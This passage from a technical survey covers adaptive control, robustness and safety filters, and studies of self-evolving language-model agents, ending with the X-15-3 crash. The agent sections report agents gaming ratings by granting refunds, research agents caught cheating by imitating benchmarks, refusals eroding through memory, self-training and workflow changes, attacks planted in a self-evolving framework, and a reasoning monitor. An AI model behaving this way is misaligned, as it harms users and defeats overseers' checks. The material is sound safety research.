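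The same happens with a weak sensor. If the controller receives only $c\,x_t$ plus noise, the error grows without limit as the product $cb$ tends to zero. Measuring the hidden state in different units doesn't help, because this scales $b$ and $c$ inversely and leaves $cb$ unchanged.

In the worst case, the gradient error grows exponentially with the number of states in the plant. Ziemann and colleagues construct a chain of states in which each state passes twice its value to the next, and the control acts only on the first link. The plant is stable even without control, but for $d$ states the gradient error is at least of order $4^d/\sqrt{NT}$. Each extra state therefore multiplies the data needed for the same accuracy by 16.

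These results fit the slower training that Xu and colleagues saw at lower visible heights, but nobody has shown that noisy gradients caused it. Xu and colleagues conjecture instead that, on a hard plant, only nearly optimal policies earn enough reward to learn from. The theorem also concerns a single gradient estimate, and a learner that computes its controller from a fitted model may not need one.

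*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for any algorithm that learns from an expert's demonstrations, there is an unstable plant that the expert keeps stable but on which the learned policy's errors grow exponentially over time. This is true even if the policy can use its whole history. The result is again a worst case, and several strategies reduce the problem for one unstable plant with a single state.

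### Accuracy and robustness in classifiers

Researchers have described a similar conflict in image classifiers between ordinary accuracy and robustness, the ability to keep giving the right answer when an adversary changes the image slightly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) argues that this conflict is inherent and doesn't just result from poor training.

An example shows how it can arise. Suppose one feature of an image, with the value $+1$ or $-1$, matches the correct label 95% of the time. A hundred other features each equal 0.3 times the label plus noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that adds up the hundred weak features is right 99.9% of the time. But if an adversary shifts every feature by 0.6 against the label, each weak feature equals $-0.3$ times the label on average, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only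 the strong feature stays 95% accurate under this attack, because the shift is too small to change that feature's sign.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to one formula fitted to the results, when accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the change needed to fool a model shrinks by about two thirds.

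In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness for a control system that estimates a plant's state from camera readings. The system uses a linear filter with a constant gain $K$, which sets how much each reading changes the estimate. Among such filters, lower error under the expected sensor noise always comes with greater sensitivity to a change in that noise.

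In the simplest case, the state has variance 1 and is new at every step, and the camera adds noise of variance $R$. The estimate is $K$ times the reading, and its mean squared error is

$$(1-K)^2 + K^2R.$$

In clear weather, with $R = 0.25$, the best gain is 0.8, which gives an error of 0.20. A more cautious gain of 0.5 gives an error of 0.31. If rain raises $R$ to 2.5, the cautious gain does better, with an error of 0.88 compared with 1.64. Al Makdah and colleagues saw the same reversal in a simulated vehicle.

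The theorem applies only to constant gains. A filter that detected the rain and lowered its gain to 0.29 would reduce the error to 0.71, better than either constant gain, and it could return to 0.8 when the rain stopped. Adaptation again avoids a tradeoff here, provided the filter measures the noise correctly and quickly enough.

For classifiers, the main reply is *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), which proves that if images of different classes are always far enough apart, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust. The remaining difficulty is finding it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any amount of training data, there are problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn one that is both accurate and robust. In the proof's example, the robust features are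 the corners of a high-dimensional cube, and each corner may have either label. A 30-dimensional cube has about a billion corners, so a million examples reveal at most 0.1% of the labels. More data would solve that particular problem, so the conflict there comes from limited data and is not permanent.

In practice, extra data brings diminishing returns. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and found that robustness improved only logarithmically with the amount of data.

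The gap had narrowed by 2026 but not closed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same architecture, though one was 0.4 points more accurate. The average ImageNet accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while that of the best ordinary model rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024. In the other three tests, the average gap ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but for many models Bunzel had to estimate the ordinary accuracy from a related architecture.

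### Safety filters and what they cost

A safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter doesn't reduce performance, although many researchers assumed that filtering must. A perfect filter replaces an action only if the action could take the plant out of the largest control-invariant set, which contains every state from which the plant can be kept safe forever.

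The proof uses the fact that a fixed, perfect filter makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged. The filtered policies are therefore exactly the safe policies, so the best filtered policy achieves as much reward as the best safe one. A learner behind the filter can change its policy any number of times and by any amount without causing a violation. With such a filter, unlimited adaptation is compatible with a hard safety guarantee, so no conservation law can hold between the two.

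The difficulty is now in designing the filter, because the designer has to know the plant well enough to calculate that set. Saligrama's learners lacked this information, so a filter for the braking car would have to be designed for the weakest possible brakes and would hold the car well below the speed that is actually safe.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. The first simulates each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepts the action if the car can still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the resulting policies earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. The second uses a neural network to estimate whether a state is safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred in training without a filter.

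Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a filter for a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of a zone representing a person. In one task the robot walks, and in the other it is also pushed at the start. They compared their filter with the strictest setting of one that treats the robot as a simple moving point.

| Filter | Walking: safe runs | Walking: reward | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: reward |
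|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Simplified model | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% | 80 |

In the walking task, the learned filter reduced the reward by less than 3%, and about two of 4,096 runs were unsafe. When the robot was pushed, the filter reduced the reward by 35%, because the robot learned to fall away from the person when it could not both keep its balance and stay clear. The learned filter's safety advantage over the simpler filter in that task is small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues state that their filter has no formal guarantee because of errors in learning. They also demonstrated it on a real robot, but without statistics.

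A filter reduces performance more if the policy has not adapted to it. In another of their tests, a simulated car earned 19.2 when its policy trained with the filter in place, and 9.0 when the policy trained without allowing for the filter's corrections. A filter can also interfere less if it plans further ahead. On a real four-legged robot, *Shield-Loco* (2026) found that a filter planning eight steps ahead intervened less aggressively than one planning six.

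In other tests on real robots, filters improved performance as well as safety, because a robot that crashes doesn't finish its task. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot completed all ten obstacle courses with a learned filter, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) reports higher success rates and fewer collisions over 180 runs with a filter that uses only a colour camera.

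The filters in the tests above were fixed after training. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) compared a fixed filter with one that keeps learning during operation, on tasks that involve moving soft objects. In the transporting task, 57.8% of runs were safe without a filter, 80.2% with the adapting filter, and 18.2% with the fixed filter. The fixed filter did worse than no filter because it no longer matched the conditions or the policy it was supposed to correct. Adaptation made this system much safer on average, but about one run in five was still unsafe.

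## Experiments on language-model agents that keep learning

When robots handled soft objects, the safety filter that kept learning was much safer than the fixed one. Most experiments on language-model agents have found the opposite. An agent that learns from its own work often becomes more likely to carry out harmful requests, even when nobody has tried to corrupt it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution and separately tests changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

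### Self-training

In self-training, a model invents its own exercises and updates its weights according to how well it solves them. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after self-training with Absolute Zero, a method in which the exercises are coding puzzles that a computer can check.

The first three tests in the table use harmful requests, and their figures show the percentage of responses that a judge model counted as safe. RedCode-Gen uses requests for malware, and its figures show the percentage that the model refused. Each cell gives the result before and after self-training.

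| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Some of these differences are small. The first, 18 requests out of 400, could be due to chance, but all fourteen comparisons went in the same direction. The largest change was in the smaller coding model, which refused 50 of 160 malware requests before self-training and one afterwards. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on two models, testing them every ten steps for 200 steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

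Base models have not had the training that normally teaches models to refuse, so these results might not apply to a finished assistant. But Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has had such training, also became less safe after learning from planning tasks it had generated. A computer-use agent completed 39.5% of a set of risky tasks before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. It became much worse at avoiding phishing websites but did better on tasks involving CAPTCHAs.

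Shao and colleagues report that safety fell even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier fine-tuning studies with similar results. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and Goel and colleagues (2026) found that training for helpfulness can make a model worse at keeping private information in its proper context.

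A small calculation shows when such a loss is unavoidable. Let $d$ be the change in a model's weights. For small changes, the gain on the task is roughly $g\cdot d$, where $g$ is the direction that improves the task fastest. Suppose that refusals depend on a single direction $s$ and that moving along it costs $\tfrac12 k\,(s\cdot d)^2$. Take $g$ and $s$ to have length 1 and to meet at an angle $\varphi$. The shortest update that achieves a gain $G$ follows $g$, and it costs

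$$\tfrac12\,k\,G^2\cos^2\varphi.$$

An update at right angles to $s$ achieves the same gain without affecting refusals, but it must be $1/\sin\varphi$ times as long. When $\varphi$ is 60 degrees, the update is 15% longer, and at 10 degrees it is almost six times as long. Improving the task necessarily weakens refusals only when the two directions coincide.

In a real model, refusals depend on many directions, and a trainer has to find them from examples. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) aims for a training method that maximises task performance while provably limiting the loss of safety. It defines that loss as a fall in the average probability of refusing a given set of harmful prompts, so the limit would cover only prompts like those in the set.

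### Memory

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. The model refused 99.4% of the malware requests in RedCode-Gen without these notes, but only 54.4% with the notes in its context. The rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the notes, the model neither refused nor fully complied.

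In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether any long text in front of the request would have had this effect. They gave seven models memories gathered only from harmless web and household tasks, then measured how often the models carried out harmful tasks. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and test.

In one version of the experiment, the agent kept adding to its memory as it worked. GPT-4o then carried out 51 of 100 harmful browser tasks, compared with 37 before it had any memories. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with instructions of the same length, it carried out 38. Four other models showed a similar pattern on this test. The added instructions included clarifications and constraints, which may have encouraged caution, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of length.

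Most of the memories describe how to complete a task, and few describe when to stop. In one household test, the task is to pour water over an alarm clock and turn it on. The agent retrieves memories with advice to locate the right object first and avoid distractions. That is sensible for most household tasks, but here it helps the agent do something dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how many memories the agent retrieved. Retrieving more led to more unsafe behaviour, although each memory was harmless. In a long run with one model, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose slightly, from about 52% to just over 55% after more than 800 steps, and the increase did not reverse.

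A single experience can cause a much more abrupt change. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, when it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

They also wrote 40 histories in which bad practice had led to good ratings, and gave them to seven models. The models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. This test measures how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often an agent would produce one by itself.

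### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested the tools that agents write by giving 25 pairs of tasks to agents built on eight models. The first task in each pair was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a reusable tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second called for a similar tool in a situation where a careless one would be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, which is the rate for the worst model.

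In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool itself was flawed, and in the other half the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The experiment shows that these agents often write and use insecure code, but it does not show that reusing tools makes them less safe, because no agent attempted the second task without the earlier tool.

In the workflow test, which did have a baseline, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the steps Qwen2.5-72B follows to solve coding problems. Afterward, the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

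The improved workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and selected the best one, tending to favor detailed answers. That tendency alone could explain most of the fall in refusals. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each attempt, independently of the others, and any answer is selected over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, or $0.363^3 = 4.8\%$ of the time. In practice, three attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so other changes to the workflow probably contributed. Still, a workflow can become less safe without any change in how the model responds to a single request.

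### Learning agents and their non-learning copies

Agents behave differently from run to run, so a failure after learning may not be caused by what the agent learned. Das and colleagues therefore ran each learning agent alongside a copy that could not learn. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to emails, a calendar, and financial and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the agent first did ordinary tasks and could update either its instructions, its memory, or its tools. The researchers then switched learning off and ran safety tests, all of which an agent could complete without breaking any rule.

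Learning raised the agents' completion rate on these test tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%. The learning agents broke a safety rule in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies never broke one. For example, one agent had written a tool that removed private details only when that option was turned on, when it should have removed them by default.

The zero results from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. A search program rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the learning agent failed and its copy passed. Across all 3,435 attempts, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%). In 242 of these attempts, only the copy failed. The eight-percentage-point gap is a better estimate of the effect than the headline figures, though the search may have inflated it too.

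### The self-evolution trilemma

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that no society of AI agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from people and outside data, and safety that never declines. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

In their model, the agents in round $t$ have parameters $\Theta_t$ and produce outputs with a probability distribution $P_t$. A second distribution, $\pi^*$, describes the outputs that human values would favour, and nearly all of it lies on a set of safe outputs. Wang and colleagues measure the departure from safety by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

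$$D(\pi^*\,\|\,P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

In each round, the agents generate $N$ outputs, perhaps with a filter of their own, and retrain on them. Isolation means that the next parameters depend on human values only through the current ones. The data-processing inequality, which Saligrama's proof also used, then gives

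$$I(\pi^*;\,\Theta_{t+1}) \ \le\ I(\pi^*;\,\Theta_t).$$

In words, the parameters can't gain information about human values from one round to the next.

A kind of output with probability $p$ is missing from a batch of $N$ outputs with probability $(1-p)^N$. A kind that appears on average once in 10,000 outputs is therefore missing from about 37% of batches of 10,000. Wang and colleagues then assume that when a kind of output and everything similar to it are missing from a batch, retraining tends to make that kind rarer. Under this assumption, rare safe outputs gradually disappear, and the divergence grows either because unsafe outputs replace them or because the agents repeat a narrower range of safe ones.

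### Why safety need not vanish in a closed loop

Under the inequality, information about human values cannot increase, but it can stay constant. Agents that store a copy of their original parameters keep all the information they started with, however long they run in isolation.

Agents can also lose information about human values without becoming dangerous. In the simplest process that fits Wang and colleagues' assumptions, each round sets the probability of every output to its frequency in the last batch. An output that is missing from one batch can never return, so eventually the agents can only repeat a single output, which makes them useless. But the expected share of safe outputs stays the same in every round, so if 99% of outputs are safe at the start, there is a 99% chance that the remaining output is safe.

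The divergence is a poor measure of danger for the same reason. Suppose human values favour two safe answers equally. Agents that give one of them 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time have a divergence of 1.61, although they never give an unsafe answer. Agents that give each safe answer 45% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time have a divergence of only 0.11.

An isolated system can become safer. In the model, agents can filter their own outputs before training on them. If 99% of outputs are safe and the filter discards half of the unsafe ones, about 99.5% of the training data is safe. The filter can use only what the agents already know about human values, but that may be enough to improve their behaviour.

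The proof shows that a closed loop adds no information about human values and, under an extra assumption, that its outputs may lose variety. This is a limitation if the agents later face situations in which their original values give no guidance. The proof doesn't imply that safety must vanish, and it doesn't apply to systems that receive outside correction. Wang and colleagues propose outside checks on the training data, fresh data from the real world and periodic returns to an earlier version.

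Their experiments used two self-evolving systems built on Qwen3-8B, one that updated its weights and one that updated its memory. Over 20 rounds, both became less truthful and easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. The first system's average harmfulness score on 50 adversarial requests rose from an already fairly high 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Neither system was compared with one that received outside correction, so the experiments can't show that isolation caused the decline. Wang and colleagues also describe conversations on Moltbook, including one in which agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism. These selected conversations illustrate possible failures but don't show how common they are.

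### Repairs and their side effects

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of change. They gave the model additional safety training after its self-training, instructed the agent with a memory to treat its notes as references and make its own decision, and added an instruction to pay attention to safety to the prompt for the workflow's selection step.

| What changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After repair |
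|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The additional training recovered almost three quarters of the loss, and the two instructions recovered about a quarter each. Another instruction had a much larger effect. When Shao and colleagues asked agents to package software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused 7% of the time. When they told it to assess the software's safety first, it refused 69% of the time. These first attempts took little effort, so their partial success is weak evidence of what a more serious repair could achieve.

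When Zhao and colleagues included examples of refusing harmful tasks in the agent's memory, its unsafe behaviour rose much less, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks. This trade-off between safety and usefulness may have little to do with learning, because a fixed model told to refuse more often would probably also refuse some harmless requests.

A monitor can block individual responses without changing the agent's memory. Das and colleagues built one that looks for unresolved risks in a model's written reasoning. On test data from one model, it caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful responses when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. A flawed tool can cause harm even when the reasoning that leads to its use shows no sign of risk.

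Choosing which updates an agent should adopt is also difficult. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) studied agents that learn to trade in simulated markets. The agents generated some candidate updates that would have substantially improved their results on new tasks, but the updates they selected consistently achieved less. Lin and colleagues identify evaluating candidates as the main bottleneck. They measured trading performance, not safety, but a gate that judges safety would also have to tell good updates from bad ones.

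Deliberate attacks are harder to stop. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 40 attacks in Hermes, a self-evolving framework, and its security scanner blocked one. The survey of 683 papers by Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again. It is harder to prove that a repair works than to prove a weakness with one successful attack, because the repair has to work everywhere the agent might reuse what it learned.

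### Agents that made models safer

Further training can also reduce unsafe behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) demonstrated this with AI agents acting as safety researchers. The study covered ten failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tested them on a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

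Each method received a score based on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

and then took the geometric mean. Raising a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as one half. A method that achieves 0.8 on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, while one that achieves 0.5 on all three scores 0.5. The agents therefore had to improve every benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, though a small loss could pass this check.

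For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost every failure in simulated conversations. Methods the agents developed with only one benchmark did not generalise.

The researchers also gave 28 people with AI safety experience up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted one. The comparison favours the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs in which a monitor found cheating, such as building training data to imitate a benchmark.

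The study is strong evidence that changing a model's weights doesn't always make it less safe. But the researchers trained its models to be safe, whereas Absolute Zero trained models only to solve puzzles. People chose the benchmarks, and a separate program scored every method, so the models received the kind of outside information that Wang and colleagues' isolated societies lack. The researchers also kept the models fixed during testing, so it remains an open question whether they would stay safe while learning something else.

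### Measuring a trade-off

To measure a trade-off between adaptivity and safety, an experiment would have to vary how much an agent adapts while holding its gains on ordinary tasks fixed. None of the experiments above does both. Zhao and colleagues come closest by varying the number of retrieved memories, but they don't hold task success constant.

This matters because a more capable agent is also better at completing harmful tasks. Suppose an agent attempts every harmful task it receives and succeeds at 40% of them. If practice raises its success rate to 60%, the measured rate of harm rises by half, although the agent is no more willing to cause harm. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this effect in the household tests, where 18% to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, did so mainly because a memory had corrected the format of the agent's output. Tests that count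 refusals are less affected, and refusals also fell in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

A better experiment could compare learning methods that reach the same task score but change the agent by different amounts. Lin and colleagues' trading benchmark already has most of the necessary setup. It saves the agent after each of five updates, compares it with one that doesn't learn, and repeats the test with the learned material switched off. Measuring refusals and safety violations instead of trading scores would make it a safety test. The experiment would still need a measure of how much the agent changes, such as the number of stored notes or how far its behaviour shifts on harmless tasks.

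The trading results show no sign of a fixed ratio between learning and forgetting. SkillBoost, the method with the largest gain on similar new tasks, lost less of its earlier ability than the agent that did not learn. SkillOpt gained about half as much and lost more. In Das and colleagues' tests, one model that learned new tools had a task completion rate 12.5 percentage points lower than its non-learning copy, and it broke safety rules that the copy followed. Its loss of safety therefore cannot have been a trade-off for better performance.

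## Deployed systems that adapt, and rules that restrict them

Accident investigators cannot rerun a crash with the adaptation switched off, as researchers can with a learning agent, so they have to work out from recordings and simulations what the adaptation contributed. The crash of the X-15-3 on 15 November 1967, which killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams, has been reconstructed this way several times. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident in which the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control died.

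### What the X-15-3's controller changed

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that climbed above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work, and then glided back into dense air. A surface movement that hardly turns the aircraft at the top of the flight can turn it violently lower down. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s, but the X-15-3 had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that changed its gains automatically.

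The gain set how strongly the surfaces responded to a difference between the rotation the pilot had asked for and the rotation that sensors measured. The MH-96 raised the gain until the loop was about to oscillate and tried to hold it there. To find that point, it passed its own output $\delta_{ad}$ through a filter $G_f$, which let through only frequencies near those at which the loop would become unstable. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), write the signal that drove the gain as

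$$y = |G_f\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set},$$

where $k_{set}$ is the largest oscillation allowed. The gain fell when $y$ was positive and rose when it was negative.

This design needed neither air density measurements nor an accurate aerodynamic model, but it relied entirely on the size of one oscillation, which could be misleading. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (Thompson and Welsh, 1970) reports that electrical noise, turbulence and sharp stick movements lowered the gain even when the loop was far from unstable, because they all contain some of the filter's frequencies.

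Large, slow signals could raise the gain too far because the electronics had a maximum output. For example, if the maximum is 10 and a large command pushes the signal to 12, an oscillation of size 1 makes the signal swing between 11 and 13, but the electronics put out a constant 10. The filter then detects no oscillation, so the gain rises even though the loop may already be unstable. Both errors occurred on the X-15-3's last flight.

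### The last flight

One minute after the X-15-3 separated from its B-52 carrier, the motor of an experiment in the X-15's wing pod began to arc. NASA (2015) explains that the motor was a commercial part that had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, but that nobody had tested it for thin air. The arcing put noise into the aircraft's electrical system, and the noise lowered the gains.

The gains also determined whether the aircraft could fire the small rockets that turned it in thin air. The MH-96 armed the rockets when the average gain rose above 90% and disarmed them when it fell below 60%, so the noise kept them off for most of the time that Adams needed them. Nothing in the cockpit showed this. By chance, the rockets came back on just before each planned manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when Adams tested it. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control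 System* (1971), engineers had met a milder form of the problem during development, when a sharp stick movement could briefly disengage the rockets. They had added a filter and changed the switching logic, but these changes did not protect against persistent noise.

The aircraft's nose drifted to the right. Adams's main attitude instrument had two modes, and he had switched it to the one pilots seldom used. Barshi, Statler and Orr conclude from his control movements, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, that he later read it as if it were in the normal mode. When he took manual control of the rockets, he turned the aircraft further off course. It was flying sideways by the time it reached 240,000 feet, and it entered a spin near Mach 5. Ground controllers had seen erratic data for several minutes and had heard Adams report malfunction lights. Thirty-six seconds before he reported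 the spin, they told him he was in good shape.

The spin ended at about 120,000 feet, with the aircraft upside down in a steep dive. The gains were at their maximum by then, because Adams's large commands and the fast rotation had masked the oscillation that normally reduced them. The pitch gain should have fallen in the denser air, but it stayed high, and the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second.

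At that speed, one full swing takes about 1.5 seconds. A surface moving smoothly by 10 degrees to each side reaches 26 degrees per second at 0.41 cycles per second. It falls behind any command of that size that oscillates faster, and its late corrections add to the oscillation. The same kind of speed limit also contributed to the Gripen crash. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so Adams lost control of both. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

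### How far the controller was to blame

According to Barshi and colleagues, the electrical disturbance started the accident, and loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared. They also think he could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required. The original investigation named vertigo as a contributing factor, as Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments.

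Thompson and Welsh write that the crash "cannot be attributed solely to the adaptive concept", but they do not clear it of blame, since the adaptive feature was supposed to work despite such practical complications. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation.

Adaptation contributed at two points. The rockets switched off because the designers had also used the adaptive gain to control them, a job an ordinary pressure sensor could have done. The final oscillation is harder to separate from adaptation, because the rule for changing the gain raised the gain to a dangerous value. A constant gain chosen for dense air might still not have saved an aircraft that was already upside down at nearly five times the speed of sound.

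NASA's 1971 report describes two previous flights on which saturation briefly left the aircraft uncontrollable in roll. Pilots rated the MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain system in most phases of flight, but better above the atmosphere and during re-entry, where it damped oscillations earlier.

One accident is too little evidence to conclude that the adaptive aircraft was more dangerous than the other two. The X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights with the MH-96. If every flight had carried the same risk, the single fatal accident would have had a 33% chance of happening on that aircraft. One accident in 65 flights is compatible with a true accident rate between about 0.04% and 8%.

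### A newer controller in simulation

Dydek and colleagues asked how a modern adaptive controller would have performed. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and cut the right tail surface's effectiveness by 80% at 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, left its course near the top of its climb, and fell in a spin while the gain oscillated. Unlike the real aircraft, it never recovered from the spin.

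Their replacement has a fixed part, with gains designed for ten points along the planned flight, and an adaptive part that adds the correction

$$\delta_{ad} = \theta_x^{\mathsf T}x + \theta_d.$$

Here $x$ is the state, and $\theta_x$ and $\theta_d$ are parameters that the controller adjusts to make the aircraft behave more like a reference model. Two safeguards limit the adjustment. First, the controller calculates how much of the error arises because a control surface has reached the end of its travel, and adapts only to the rest. Otherwise the parameters would keep growing in response to an error that no parameter value could remove. Second, the controller pulls the parameters back if they exceed a preset size.

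After the same failure, the damaged surface could do only as much as a healthy one limited to 6 degrees instead of 30. The simulated aircraft still completed its flight almost as accurately as it did without the failure.

The result shows that an adaptive controller can handle a severe fault that defeats the MH-96, but it is less informative about the crash. In Thompson and Welsh's account, no tail surface lost its effect; the noise lowered the gains and disarmed the rockets, which the simulation doesn't include. Dydek and colleagues describe a limit on how far the simulated surfaces can move but none on how fast, although the real surfaces were oscillating at their top speed. They also wrote that no recorded flight data were available, but Thompson and Welsh had published a time history in 1970.

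One simulated fault is far too little evidence for their claim that a modern controller would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe. The new controller also used more measurements than the MH-96, and they don't report a run with only its fixed part, so the adaptive part's share of the improvement is unknown. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and discusses how the events "might have led" to the crash.

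### Adaptive controllers with better records

Adaptive controllers have long been used on land and at sea. Åström and Wittenmark's 1995 textbook describes commercial ship autopilots and industrial process controllers that adjust themselves. The ships and processes they control usually change slowly, and an operator can often switch to manual control before an error becomes dangerous.

Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, lists the X-36, an unstable tailless aircraft flown in 1997, and the JDAM guided bomb among the successes of adaptive flight control. Adaptation removed the need for wind-tunnel tests that would have cost an estimated 8 to 10 million dollars. But it handled only slow changes, and faster adaptation caused high-frequency oscillations through the same conflict between time scales that made the MIT rule unstable.

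Hovakimyan also reports 2010 tests of a newer method on a small-scale model of an airliner. Pilots who moved the control surfaces directly failed in all three attempts to hold the stalled aircraft at a steep angle, while the adaptive controller succeeded twice. The pilots had no feedback controller in those attempts, so a fixed controller might have succeeded too. In another test, engineers artificially removed so much of the aircraft's stability that the pilot called a halt. The controller returned to normal as soon as they restored the stability.

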